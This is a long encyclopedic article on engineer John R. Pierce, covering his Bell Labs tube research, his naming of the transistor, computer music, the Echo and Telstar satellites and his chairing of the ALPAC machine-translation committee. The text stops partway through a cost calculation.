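# John R. Pierce: Bell Labs engineer, communications-satellite pioneer and critic of early claims for AI

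## Who was John R. Pierce, and what did he do at Bell Labs and afterwards?

John Robinson Pierce (1910–2002) was an American electrical engineer who spent 35 years at Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs), the research company of the US telephone monopoly. Engineers remember him chiefly for communications satellites. He proposed them in 1954, three years before the first satellite launch, and his work led to two of the earliest, Echo and Telstar. He also named the transistor, wrote science fiction as J. J. Coupling and helped start computer music.

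People who work on language technology know Pierce for chairing ALPAC, the committee whose 1966 report ended most US government funding of machine translation, and for publishing a letter in 1969 that attacked research on speech recognition. He was equally dismissive of artificial intelligence in general. *John Robinson Pierce* (David, Mathews and Noll, 2004), a memoir by three former colleagues for the National Academy of Sciences, quotes his remark that "artificial intelligence is mostly real stupidity". Yet he had backed satellites and computer music when people above him in the company doubted both.

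### Caltech and the first vacuum tubes

Pierce went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to become a chemist but did badly at chemistry. He built and flew gliders, so he considered aeronautical engineering, but he disliked drafting and chose electrical engineering because it involved less. He received his bachelor's degree in 1933, master's in 1934 and doctorate in 1936. For his thesis, according to Mathews (2003) in *John Robinson Pierce*, he built a tunable filter that removed the lowest frequency from a complex wave. Jobs were scarce in the Depression. In *John R. Pierce*, an oral history for Caltech, Pierce (1979) gave one of his professors, Samuel Mackeown, the entire credit for the job he got at Bell Labs in 1936.

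AT&T and its manufacturer, Western Electric, jointly owned Bell Labs. Together with the operating telephone companies, they made up the Bell System, which ran most US telephone service as a regulated monopoly. Pierce's new managers told him to research vacuum tubes, the amplifying devices that long-distance telephony then depended on, and otherwise left him alone. He knew almost nothing about the subject. He later thought this much freedom was "close to cruel and unusual punishment" for a beginner.

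Pierce first worked on electron multipliers at Bell Labs. In these tubes, an electron strikes a metal plate and knocks out several more, which strike the next plate, and so on, turning a very small current into a large one. The hard part was shaping the plates so that each one focused its electrons on the next. In *My Work With Vacuum Tubes At Bell Laboratories*, Pierce (1991) described how he solved this problem with William Shockley, a physicist who had joined at about the same time. They stretched a thin rubber sheet over supports whose heights represented the voltages on the plates, then rolled ball bearings down it. The bearings followed very nearly the paths that electrons would take.

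The multipliers worked well, but the Bell System had no use for them. Pierce then tried to make amplifiers for telephone cables by deflecting a beam of electrons past a sharp edge. Ordinary tubes kept improving while he worked, and electrons took too long to cross his tubes. The lasting result was a by-product, the electron gun he published in 1940. Electrons repel one another, which makes a narrow beam hard to keep in shape. Pierce placed electrodes outside the beam to produce the same field as a much wider flow, which kept the electrons at the edge on course. Engineers still use the "Pierce gun". Sanford (2002), in *John Pierce, father of communications satellites, dead at 92*, mentions its use in the tubes that power the Stanford Linear Accelerator.

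Pierce's contribution to wartime radar began with a wiring mistake. He had built a klystron, a microwave tube that speeds up some electrons and slows others so that the beam gathers into bunches. He meant it as an amplifier, and it increased power about tenfold (10 decibels). Then he accidentally made one grid negative, which turned the electrons back, and the tube began to generate about 100 milliwatts of microwaves. Changing the voltage on the reflecting electrode shifted the frequency by about 20 megahertz.

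A radar receiver needs this kind of oscillator because it mixes the oscillator's steady signal with the faint echo to produce a lower frequency, which is easier to amplify. Voltage tuning lets the receiver follow a transmitter whose frequency drifts. Pierce rebuilt the device in a simpler form with a single resonator, and every American radar working at a wavelength of 10 centimetres used it. He and Gerald Shepherd planned a metal version, which Shepherd designed, and all the 3-centimetre sets used that. Mathews writes that Pierce developed the reflex klystron, but Pierce said that he had "stumbled on it" and that an earlier tube described by Simon Ramo came close.

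### How the traveling-wave tube amplifies

During the war, Britain sent Pierce its classified reports on tube research. One of them described a tube built by Rudolf Kompfner, an Austrian émigré, in which a microwave signal travels in step with a beam of electrons and grows stronger as it goes. Pierce would work on this device for the next decade. He met Kompfner at Oxford in November 1944. Pierce had come close to the idea before reading the report. He had calculated how a slow wave affects electrons, but he had not built a tube or worked out the electrons' effect on the wave.

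The tube works like this:

1. An electron gun sends a narrow beam down the middle of a long wire coil, or helix. The signal enters the helix at the same end. It runs along the wire at nearly the speed of light, but because the wire winds round and round, the signal advances down the tube only about as fast as the electrons.
2. Each electron therefore stays beside the same part of the wave for a long time. In some parts the wave's electric field speeds electrons up, and in others it slows them down. Fast electrons catch up with slow ones, and the beam gathers into bunches.
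3. The bunches of charge set up a wave on the helix in their turn, which strengthens the signal.
4. A stronger signal bunches the electrons more tightly, and tighter bunches strengthen the signal further. The wave grows exponentially until it leaves the far end of the helix.

The added energy comes from the motion of the beam. On average the electrons leave slower than they came in.

Kompfner had analysed the interaction as a series of steps back and forth between wave and beam, and his colleague Joseph Hatton summed the series. Pierce described the tube in terms of several waves travelling together, only one of which grows and supplies the output. He wanted a physical explanation as well as equations, and the one he liked best came from Lan Chu of MIT. When a slow wave of electron bunches forms on a moving beam, the beam has less kinetic energy than before, so the wave can be said to have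 negative energy. If this wave is coupled to the signal on the helix, which has positive energy, both can grow while the total energy stays the same.

Much of Pierce's contribution was more practical. A signal could also travel backwards along the helix, making the tube oscillate instead of amplifying. He calculated that making the middle of the helix absorb energy would prevent this with little loss of gain. The tube also needed heavy magnets to hold the beam together. In 1953 he proposed a field that reversed direction at regular intervals along the tube, which much lighter magnets could supply. His tubes gave gains of tens of decibels at a time when Kompfner had lost some faith in the invention. Kompfner used to say that he had invented the traveling-wave tube but Pierce had discovered it. Kompfner joined Pierce at Bell Labs in 1951.

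Pierce was also frank about his failures. In 1947 he and Bill Hebenstreit invented an amplifier in which two electron beams acted on each other without a helix, and they expected it to revolutionise the field. But the signal still had to get onto the beams and off again, which was harder with two than with one. Pierce counted it among inventions that were "wonderfully ingenious, and good for nothing".

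### Pulse-code modulation

Pierce valued Kompfner's tube because it could amplify a very wide band of frequencies at once, whereas Kompfner had valued it mainly because it might add little noise. Pierce wanted a wide band because he expected microwave links to carry digital signals. In 1948 he published "The Philosophy of PCM" with Bernard Oliver and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In pulse-code modulation, or PCM, the transmitter measures a signal at regular intervals and sends each measurement as binary digits.

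How often must it measure? If a signal contains no frequency higher than *B* hertz, then 2*B* measurements a second are enough to reconstruct it exactly. Pierce gave an example in 1979. He was explaining how computers make music, but the arithmetic is the same for PCM. A band 10,000 hertz wide needs 20,000 samples a second. No digital number is perfectly accurate, but sixteen binary digits, which can distinguish 65,536 levels, come close enough. The stream is then

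20,000 samples a second × 16 bits = 320,000 bits a second.

PCM's advantage shows over long distances. An ordinary amplifier boosts the noise on a line along with the signal, so noise builds up with each relay. A PCM relay only has to detect whether a pulse is present, and can then send out a clean new one. But PCM needs more bandwidth. By the same sampling rule, 320,000 on-off pulses a second need a channel at least 160,000 hertz wide, sixteen times the original band.

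David and colleagues trace "today's digital era" to this paper and the ideas around it. Pierce was more modest about his own forecast. He wrote in 1991 that traveling-wave tubes had seemed the answer to his dreams of very broad digital signals, but that he had been "only partly right", since most of them ended up amplifying much narrower bands.

### Naming the transistor

In December 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, in Shockley's group at Bell Labs, demonstrated the transistor, which would make most vacuum tubes obsolete. The device still had no name the following May, when Brattain ran into Pierce and asked for suggestions.

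Pierce explained how he came up with the name "transistor" in an interview quoted in PBS's *John Pierce* (1999). Engineers rated a vacuum tube by its transconductance, the change in output current for a given change in input voltage. They thought of the new device as the tube's counterpart with current and voltage exchanged, so its rating would be a "transresistance". Pierce combined that word with the names of other recent components, such as varistor and thermistor, to get "transistor". According to PBS's *Naming The Transistor* (1999), Brattain replied, "Pierce, that's it!" Bell Labs then had staff vote on a list of names. The ballot, quoted in The Register (2007), gave a slightly different derivation, combining "transconductance" or "transfer" with "varistor".

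Several accounts get this episode wrong. Saxon's (2002) *New York Times* obituary, *John Robinson Pierce, 92, Father of the Transistor, Dies*, says that Pierce headed the team that invented the transistor and that he named it in 1949. The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *John Robinson Pierce* repeats both statements. The date cannot be right, because Bell Labs announced the transistor under that name on June 30, 1948 (Computer History Museum, *1947*). Pierce (1998) gave the date as May 1948 in *The naming of the transistor*.

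Pierce did not lead the team that invented the transistor. David and colleagues describe it as an invention of Pierce's colleagues, and in 1979 Pierce named the inventors as Brattain, Bardeen and Shockley. When it was invented, he was working on traveling-wave tubes, and he first became a director four years later.

### Running research

Pierce became director of electronics research in 1952. The dates of his next promotions are less certain. *John Pierce, Bell Labs Scientist* (2002), an obituary from Lucent Technologies, which had inherited Bell Labs, lists him as director of research in electrical communications from 1955 and an executive director from 1958. The IEEE Computer Society's *John Robinson Pierce* dates the second promotion to 1961, and Mathews dates it to 1962. From 1965 until he left in 1971, Pierce was executive director of the communications sciences division, overseeing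 mathematics, computer science, speech and hearing, behavioral science, electronics and radio.

Pierce was seldom in his own office, preferring to turn up unannounced in someone else's laboratory and ask "What's new?" He could also be brutal. When people from his division took part in a conference on the use of computers that he disapproved of, he remarked that "what is not worth doing is not worth doing well."

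Pierce was careful to say that he was describing how research worked at Bell Labs, not stating company policy. Research had to bear on communication in some broad sense, which included superconductivity but excluded genetics. Beyond that, managers encouraged work either because it was very good or because it was very useful, and "the less inspired it is, the more useful it has to be". Hardly anyone questioned what a first-rate researcher was doing. Money was easy to move, so people could drop a line of work that had gone stale. Pierce thought this was much harder under government funding.

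His treatment of the psychologists in his division shows how he applied this. He sent a social psychologist to spend a month with the managers of a California telephone company, then asked him whether anything in his science could help them. The psychologist said yes, if he could hire an assistant to do the work. He and Pierce parted amicably. The experimental psychologists fared better, because they measured things and Pierce could tell whether their ideas had worked. One of them rebuilt a telephone company training course in which perhaps 30 percent of the trainees had been learning little. Afterwards, all the trainees learned a substantial amount.

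### Computer music

By that standard, music looked like a poor investment for a telephone company. The work on music began as a sideline of speech research. Max Mathews, Edward David and H. S. McDonald had built equipment that turned sound into numbers a computer could process, and turned the computer's output back into sound. Engineers could now test a new way of coding speech in weeks, by writing a program instead of building the hardware.

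Pierce and Mathews realized that the numbers need not come from a recording. In 1957 they went to a piano concert, where they loved the Schoenberg and hated the Schnabel. Pierce told Mathews that with the right program his equipment should be able to make better music than this. "Take some time and write a music program," he said. That year Mathews had a mainframe play a 17-second composition, according to Stanford News' *Max Mathews, ‘father of computer music,’ dies at 84* (2011).

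Mathews's programs, Music 1 to Music 5, used short instructions to generate the 20,000 numbers needed for each second of sound. Music 4 was written in a low-level code that became useless when Bell Labs replaced the computer it ran on. Mathews wrote Music 5 in Fortran, a language that many machines shared, and by 1979 Pierce thought that twenty or thirty places were using some form of the program. Pierce, a frustrated pianist, composed about a dozen pieces and exercises. He and Shannon also tried to measure the information content of music, with results that David and colleagues call "interesting but not successful".

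When the music began to attract public attention, AT&T's administrators asked why a telephone laboratory was working on it. Mathews, backed by Pierce and William Baker, the vice-president of research, replied that the music had grown directly out of work on compressing speech and was in turn providing useful methods for speech synthesis. The administrators accepted this answer. This account comes from a memoir that Mathews helped to write, so it presents his side, but it credits Pierce and Baker with protecting the work.

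### Back to California

Pierce left Bell Labs in 1971, at 61, to become a professor of engineering at Caltech. Bell Labs staff retired at 65, and he could expect to work longer at Caltech. He found teaching hard, and raising research money was new to him. He also missed having people around who cared what he was working on. He put much of his effort into building closer ties between the campus and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the space laboratory that Caltech runs for NASA, because he thought students needed to see real engineering problems.

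JPL later created the post of chief technologist for him. He more likely held it in 1979–82 than in 1980–83, the dates David and colleagues give. The biography for his 1984 Microwave Career Award, reproduced by the IEEE Microwave Theory and Techniques Society (2019), gives the earlier dates, as do Mathews and Sanford. In April 1979 Pierce was already working part-time at JPL and planning to do more there from the winter.

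In 1983 Pierce moved to Stanford University's Center for Computer Research in Music and Acoustics (CCRMA) as a visiting professor of music, emeritus. He stayed for more than twelve years and never asked for a salary. The center was short of money when he arrived, and he persuaded a foundation to support computer music, which brought CCRMA $2.7 million. He also recruited Mathews, who joined in 1987.

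At Stanford he worked on how people hear musical sound, and in particular on a question he had first published on in 1966: could notes sound well together outside the usual scales? Western harmony rests on the major triad, three notes whose frequencies stand in the ratio 4:5:6, and on the octave, a doubling of frequency. Pierce started from a different chord, 3:5:7. His scale repeats when the frequency has tripled, and it divides that interval into 13 steps. If the steps are equal, each one multiplies the frequency by

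3^(1/13) ≈ 1.088.

Six steps up from the bottom note give a ratio of 1.660, very close to 5:3 (1.667), and ten steps give 2.328, very close to 7:3 (2.333), so the new chord is almost perfectly in tune. However, no number of steps gives a ratio of exactly 2, so the scale has no octave. Heinz Bohlen had found the same scale independently, and musicians call it the Bohlen–Pierce scale.

### Honours

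Most of his major honours were at least partly for satellites. He received the 1963 National Medal of Science for communications theory, electron optics, traveling-wave tubes and the analysis behind satellite radio, according to NSF's *John Robinson Pierce*. The IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, recognised his work on both satellites and tubes with the 1963 Edison Medal and the 1975 Medal of Honor. David (2010), in *John R. Pierce*, explains that the National Academy of Engineering gave him its 1977 Founders Award for scholarship, meaning the books and treatises in which he set out his subjects for others. In 1985 he was one of the first two winners of the Japan Prize, for electronics and communications technology, and in 1995 he shared the Charles Stark Draper Prize with Harold Rosen for satellite communication. The Marconi Society's *John R. Pierce* dates his Marconi award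 to 1979, though some lists give 1974, and cites his advances in space and satellite technology. In April 1979 Pierce was about to leave for Rome to collect the award, which came with $25,000. He planned to spend part of the money on a survey of satellite communication and the rest on a book about musical sound.

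## How did Pierce's ideas lead to the Echo and Telstar satellites?

In *Telstar, A History*, Pierce (1990) credited his satellite work as much to science fiction as to his engineering at Bell Labs. At 20, as a Caltech student, he took second place in a contest with a science fiction story. By his own count in *ECHO*, he eventually published 22 stories and 22 factual articles in science fiction magazines.

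Pierce signed the factual articles J. J. Coupling. The pen name let him avoid Bell Labs' procedures for releasing its engineers' technical articles. It matches "jj coupling", an atomic physics term for one way the spins and orbital motions of an atom's electrons combine.

"Don't Write, Telegraph", a Coupling article published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1952, led fairly directly to the satellites. In it, Pierce calculated the power needed to send radio signals between the Earth and the moon, planets and stars. According to Invention & Technology's *The Inflatable Satellite*, he also suggested using huge balloons to bounce radio waves between ground stations. Pierce himself recalled that he made his balloon calculations two years later.

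### The Princeton talk

Pierce's reputation as an engineer who wrote science fiction brought him invitations to lecture on space travel. He showed photographs taken from captured V-2 rockets and, without permission, slides of Chesley Bonestell's paintings of the planets. In October 1954 he was due to speak to the Princeton section of the Institute of Radio Engineers, and he thought these listeners deserved something more serious. He already knew how to calculate the power for a radio link through space, so he applied the method to satellites that would connect two places on Earth. He considered three kinds:

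- Corner reflectors, which send a beam straight back where it came from. This made them useless for reaching a second station.
- Balloons 100 feet across, which scatter radio waves in all directions. Any station in view could pick up the signal, but it would be extremely weak.
- Active satellites, which receive a signal, amplify it and send it back. They could fly low, or more than 20,000 miles up in a synchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and stays above one point.

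Pierce was delighted to find that existing microwave equipment could span an ocean with either balloons or active satellites. Martin Summerfield, a Princeton professor, suggested that he publish the talk, and "Orbital Radio Relays" appeared in *Jet Propulsion* in April 1955. But no rocket could yet launch these satellites, and Pierce doubted that the vacuum tubes and transistors of the day would be reliable in space.

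### How much power comes back from a balloon?

Ruthroff and Jakes (1961), in *Project Echo*, set out the calculation for the balloon that NASA eventually launched. A transmitting antenna with gain G₁ concentrates the power Pₜ towards the balloon, a distance d₁ away. The balloon intercepts whatever falls on its cross-section σ and scatters it evenly in all directions, so the signal spreads out a second time over the distance d₂ to the receiver. A receiving antenna with gain G₂ collects power from an area of λ²G₂/4π, where λ is the wavelength. The received power is therefore

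Pᵣ = Pₜ G₁ G₂ λ² σ ÷ ((4π)³ d₁² d₂²).

For the link from California to New Jersey, Ruthroff and Jakes assumed a 10-kilowatt transmitter working at 2,390 megahertz, a wavelength of 0.125 metres. The antenna gains were 53.3 and 43.3 decibels, or about 214,000 and 21,400 times. With the balloon 1,000 miles up and midway between the stations, each station is about 2,640 kilometres from it. A 100-foot balloon has a cross-section of 730 square metres. So

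Pᵣ = (10⁴ × 2.14×10⁵ × 2.14×10⁴ × 0.125² × 730) ÷ (1,984 × (2.64×10⁶)⁴) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts.

This agrees with their own figure of −112.6 dBm (decibels relative to a milliwatt). In his 1979 interview, Pierce remembered the power received from Echo as "only a billionth of a billionth of a watt", or 10⁻¹⁸ watts, which is about 5,500 times too low. In *ECHO*, he said instead that an antenna on Earth would pick up about a billionth of a billionth of the signal *transmitted*. That is right to within a factor of two, since 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts is 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the 10 kilowatts transmitted.

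The same figures show why an active satellite needs much less power on the ground. Of the 10,000 watts sent to the balloon, only about 0.018 watts hit it, and the balloon could scatter no more than that. For the balloon to scatter one watt, the California station would have had to send about 560 kilowatts. In August 1959 Roy Tillotson of Bell Labs proposed an active satellite that would transmit one watt and need a ground transmitter of only one kilowatt.

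Television widened the gap, because a receiver picks up noise in proportion to the bandwidth of the signal. Tillotson's television signal was 5 megahertz wide, more than 1,600 times as wide as Echo's voice channel. Alton Dickieson, who ran Telstar's development, explained in *The Telstar Experiment* (The Bell System Technical Journal, 1963) that relaying television by balloon would require excessive transmitter power or balloons far larger than anyone could then build.

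### Getting Echo launched

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957. Pierce compared his reaction to that of a crime writer who comes home to a corpse in the living room. He then learned that William O'Sullivan, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, had already made a 100-foot balloon of aluminium-coated plastic. O'Sullivan wanted to use the drag on the balloon to measure the density of the air 1,000 miles up, but he had not been able to get it launched. Pierce and Kompfner went to Langley and tested the coating with an ohmmeter. They concluded that it would reflect almost all microwaves, and tests on samples at Bell Labs confirmed this.

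In the summer of 1958 Kompfner took part in an Air Force study at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and invited Pierce for a day to talk about balloons. William Pickering, the director of JPL, was there and promised them a ground station on the West Coast if they could find someone to launch the balloon.

Neither the Air Force nor the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, helped, although Pierce sat on ARPA's panel on satellite communication. The other members wanted a working military system at once and settled on a heavy satellite called Advent. The government abandoned it in 1962, after spending $170 million.

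Pierce also needed his own company's approval. Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, called a lunch meeting in late 1958 and rejected the idea. David and colleagues say he did so because the Justice Department was hostile to the Bell System's monopoly and he feared that the government would keep the company out of satellites anyway. Pierce recalled only that Kelly was very negative and ordered a system study, which was also very negative. Kompfner thought the project was dead, but Pierce "just didn't hear what Kelly said". Before the end of the year, Kompfner used money already in his budget to order aluminium for a receiving antenna.

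Kelly retired in early 1959, and his successor, James Fisk, supported the project. NASA agreed to supply and launch the balloon, while Bell Labs and JPL would build ground stations on opposite coasts. In the first suborbital test, that October, the rocket released the balloon, but it burst, according to *The Odyssey of Project Echo*. The first attempt to reach orbit failed on May 13, 1960, but NASA succeeded on August 12.

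### The station at Holmdel

Bell Labs built its station on Crawford Hill in Holmdel, New Jersey. Pierce and Kompfner made the main technical choices, but William Jakes ran the project. Pierce thought that if he had been in charge, "ineptitude and boredom" would have ruined it.

Arthur Crawford designed the receiving antenna, a metal horn with an opening 20 feet square, of a type that Harald Friis had invented at Holmdel. The ground gives off microwaves because it is warm, and an ordinary dish picks some of them up from the side. The horn received almost nothing from behind or below when it pointed at the sky.

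This mattered because the amplifier was a maser, which used a ruby crystal cooled with liquid helium to strengthen microwaves while adding almost no noise. An antenna that picked up heat from the ground would have wasted this advantage. Pierce estimated that the maser cut the required transmitter power to about a hundredth of what a conventional receiver would have needed. When the helium supply failed on one pass, the engineers switched to backup amplifiers, and the signal-to-noise ratio fell to about a tenth of its previous value.

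The horn's beam was only 1.2 degrees wide, so operators had to know where to point it. Pierce insisted on using computed orbits, which would work in daylight and through cloud. *Participation of Bell Telephone Laboratories in Project Echo and Experimental Results* (Jakes, 1961) describes the procedure. A NASA computer predicted the balloon's path from radio tracking and produced a punched tape with a new direction for every four seconds. A converter turned these numbers into commands for the motors. Operators then corrected the aim by telescope, by radar, or by watching the signal strength.

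They needed these corrections on the first pass, when the predicted elevation was off by up to one degree and the azimuth, or compass direction, by up to three. Errors in the tape also made the antennas swing away from the balloon, so Holmdel received a signal for only three periods of one to three minutes each. A recorded message from President Eisenhower still came through in full, so clearly that Pierce and Kompfner, listening to a loudspeaker in another building, at first took it for a local transmission.

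Over the following months the stations exchanged live conversation, music and pictures. On several passes the received power matched the prediction for a perfect 100-foot sphere, which confirmed that the formula was right and that the balloon had fully inflated. The balloon later wrinkled and the signal began to flicker. Jakes estimated that in March 1961 the balloon was still roughly spherical and at least 70 feet across.

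The horn's most famous use came almost five years after Echo's launch. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Labs were using it to measure microwave noise from the sky when they detected a faint background equivalent to a temperature of about 3 kelvins. This was radiation left over from the Big Bang, and the discovery won them a share of the 1978 Nobel Prize in physics. According to Pierce, no other antenna at the time allowed an accurate absolute measurement of noise.

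### Telstar

Echo convinced AT&T that satellites would be part of its business. In the summer of 1960 Bell Labs moved work on the active satellite from Pierce's small research department to a development department. Dickieson led the work and Eugene O'Neill was project engineer.

AT&T would pay for everything, but NASA controlled the rockets and was planning its own experimental satellite, Relay. AT&T bid to build Relay and lost to RCA. Pierce and Kompfner even asked a visiting Soviet scientist whether his country might launch Telstar. He replied that he could not take so much as a skin-diving outfit home from the United States. In July 1961 NASA agreed to launch Telstar for $3.5 million per launch. NASA would also receive a licence to use any satellite inventions that came out of the work, and the right to license them to others.

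The Thor-Delta rocket limited Telstar's design because it could put only about 180 pounds into a useful orbit. Telstar had one amplifier, which could carry a television channel in one direction or several telephone calls in both. A traveling-wave tube supplied the microwave power, and transistors and other solid-state devices did almost everything else. The solar cells could not run all the circuits continuously, so a battery supplied the extra power at peak demand, and ground stations switched the amplifier on and off by radio. Spinning kept the satellite steady. It received at about 6,000 megahertz and transmitted at about 4,000. The main ground station, at Andover, Maine, had a horn antenna with an opening nine times the area of the one at Holmdel.

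NASA launched Telstar on July 10, 1962. On the first usable pass it relayed speech, television and a photograph between Andover and Washington, and a French station received the television perfectly. The British station picked up the signal but could not use it because its antenna was set for the wrong polarization. On July 23 Telstar carried live television programmes between Europe and the United States. By early 1963 it had been used in about 400 demonstrations, including 47 of transatlantic television.

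Radiation eventually disabled Telstar. Its instruments measured far more high-energy electrons than its designers had expected. The engineers concluded that the electrons had damaged transistors in the circuits that decoded commands, and on November 23 the satellite stopped responding. Laboratory tests identified the transistors most likely to be at fault, and the engineers devised codes that bypassed them. One of these codes worked on December 20. The engineers then removed the voltage from the decoders, which allowed the transistors to recover, and Telstar was relaying television again by January 4, 1963. The trouble returned in February, and on the 21st the satellite decoded a command incorrectly and disconnected most of its electronics from the power supply. It had still not responded by mid-March.

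The Communications Satellite Act, signed on August 31, 1962, had already given a new corporation, Comsat, a monopoly of US international satellite communication. AT&T had spent $50 million, but it stopped its satellite work until it could enter the domestic market years later, which the Act did not cover. Pierce thought Congress passed the Act mainly because the government had paid for the space program and did not want an existing company to profit from it. He found this odd, since the government was glad for farmers to use its agricultural research. If David and colleagues are right about Kelly's motives, Kelly had foreseen the political outcome, though he had misjudged the technology. Pierce took the loss hard, but he said he "liked Bell Labs better than I liked satellites".

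### Who deserves the credit?

The British writer Arthur C. Clarke described worldwide radio relays through synchronous space stations before Pierce did, in the magazine *Wireless World* in October 1945. Pierce learned of Clarke's paper only around the time he and Kompfner published a paper on satellites in March 1959, and he cited it in everything he published on the subject afterward. Pierce's satellites had no crews, unlike Clarke's stations, but he did not claim to have been the first to propose that either. George Brown and Loren Jones of RCA had written enthusiastically about synchronous communications satellites in 1935, but only in their notebooks.

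Pierce's group also did not build the first communications satellite, or the kind that first went into commercial service. The US government's SCORE began relaying messages in December 1958, but its batteries lasted only 13 days and few people noticed. The first commercial satellite, Early Bird in 1965, came from Harold Rosen and his colleagues at Hughes Aircraft. Like their Syncom 2 of 1963, it was synchronous. Syncom was lighter than Telstar even though it could adjust its own position and orientation.

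Rosen had found Pierce and Kompfner's 1959 paper the most valuable thing he read on the subject. Yet when he brought his design to Holmdel in 1960, Pierce dismissed him as irresponsible. Rosen had proposed an implausibly small rocket and spent time on a ground antenna that Pierce thought irrelevant. Pierce later admitted that he had not paid enough attention. Bell Labs also preferred low orbits because its tests showed that the long delay through a synchronous satellite, combined with the echo suppressors then in use, spoiled telephone conversations. Better echo cancellers later removed most of this problem.

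Pierce's strongest claim to credit is that Echo would not have flown without him, and that Telstar would not have followed. This is complicated by O'Sullivan, who, according to EBSCO's *First Passive Communications Satellite Is Launched*, worked out independently that his balloon could relay messages. But O'Sullivan had been unable to get the 100-foot balloon launched, and Pierce and Kompfner found a second use for it, a ground station for each coast and eventually a rocket to carry it. Pierce's claim to Telstar is weaker, since Tillotson sketched the satellite and the development department built it, although AT&T had agreed to pay for it because of Echo. Pierce attributed his success partly to being on good terms with both his bosses and the engineers, and wrote that there would have been no Echo or Telstar if they had not liked him.

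## Why did Pierce's committee advise against funding machine translation?

Pierce's committee found that the US government had more translators than it used, and that no computer could translate an ordinary scientific paper well enough to use without a person correcting the translation. It therefore saw no practical reason to keep paying for machine translation. It did want the government to support computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language, and Pierce asked for more money a year for this than machine translation had been getting.

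### How Pierce came to chair ALPAC

In 1963, the year after Telstar's launch, Pierce joined the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a group of scientists who advised the president's science adviser. William Baker, his boss at Bell Labs, had been a member earlier. Pierce served until 1966, usually a couple of days a month. Towards the end of his term he felt he had done nothing but listen, so he got PSAC to set up a committee on computers in higher education, which he chaired.

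Scientists usually kept all the money they had and proposed something "very, very jazzy and new" to get more. Pierce also suggested that money for a new project might have to come out of an old one, which he recalled in 1979 was "a very unpopular idea in those days". Bell Labs, with its more or less fixed staff and income, already worked this way.

By 1963 the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had been funding machine translation for about a decade, mainly in the hope of turning Russian into English. That October the NSF's director, Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of all three to set up an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964 with Pierce as chairman. He did not explain in 1979 why the Academy had picked him. It probably helped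 that he was already advising the White House, and that he managed communications research but had no stake in machine translation.

According to the historian John Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, two of the committee's other members, David Hays of the RAND Corporation and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. John Carroll of Harvard was a psychologist, and Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute of Technology worked on artificial intelligence. Charles Hockett, a linguist at Cornell, resigned in December 1964, and another linguist, Eric Hamp of Chicago, joined two months later. No member was still building a translation system, although the committee heard evidence from several people who were.

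### Was there a shortage of translators?

In ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee first set out two grounds on which an agency could justify research:

- The field was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission.
- The work clearly promised to cut costs soon, improve performance substantially or meet an operational need.

Pierce described a similar rule at Bell Labs, where work had to be either very good or very useful. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly paid for machine translation because they expected it to be useful. So it began by asking whether anyone needed more translation.

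Pierce's committee, ALPAC, found little sign of a shortage of translators. The government's Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS) had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Around 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Earlier, 45 information offices, most of them in government, had told Congress that a lack of translators was holding them back. ALPAC wrote to all of them and got 25 replies. Nine clearly repeated the complaint, but seven of those blamed a lack of authorized posts.

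The committee suspected that agencies were translating too much. It cited a study in which referees for American journals judged articles from translated Soviet journals. They would have accepted 31 percent of the physiology articles and 23 percent of the biophysics articles, but 76 percent of the cancer articles. Heavy users of translations could also learn Russian, since several studies had found that a scientist needed 200 hours or less to learn to read it adequately in his own field.

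Government agencies spent only about $13 million a year on translation, and ALPAC was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily on mechanizing "a small and already economically depressed industry". The weakness in this argument is that cheap machine translation might have created more demand. Demand for one set of free translations was five times what the programme could supply, but the committee dismissed this because people will ask for almost unlimited amounts of anything free.

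### How good was the output?

ALPAC defined machine translation as a computer turning a text into a useful translation with no human translating or editing. It wrote that, by this definition, nobody had yet produced machine translation of general scientific text, and "none is in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, Georgetown University's project tried to produce useful output in 1962 but had to resort to post-editing, in which a person corrects the machine's translation. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division also post-edited its output.

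The committee printed samples from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. One program printed both meanings of a single Russian word, as "onion/bow". Another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". In the Air Force's version, cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics".

Orr and Small of the American Institutes for Research measured how much this hampered readers. They gave people the same Russian documents in a human translation, in the Air Force system's raw output and in a post-edited version. ALPAC reported the results as shortfalls from the human translation:

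| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Carroll ran a separate experiment for the committee, using three human and three machine translations of a Russian book called *Machine and Thought*. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen people who read scientific Russian each rated 144 sentences for clarity, from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfect). They then read the original sentence, or a careful translation of it, and rated how much it added to what they had understood from the translation being tested. A high rating meant that the translation had lost much of the original's meaning.

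The students gave the human translations average clarity scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73, although some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study.

### The cost of slow reading

Raw machine output was cheap to produce, so ALPAC worked out whether it was still cheap once readers had struggled through it. The saving S on every 1,000 Russian words is

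S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H).

Here C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the cost of a reader's hour, and N is the number of readers. T_M and T_H are the hours it takes to read the machine's version and the human one. JPRS charged the equivalent of $21.60, and raw output cost $7.63. A reader cost $10 an hour and needed 0.08 hours for the human version. The committee assumed that the machine's version took twice as long, so

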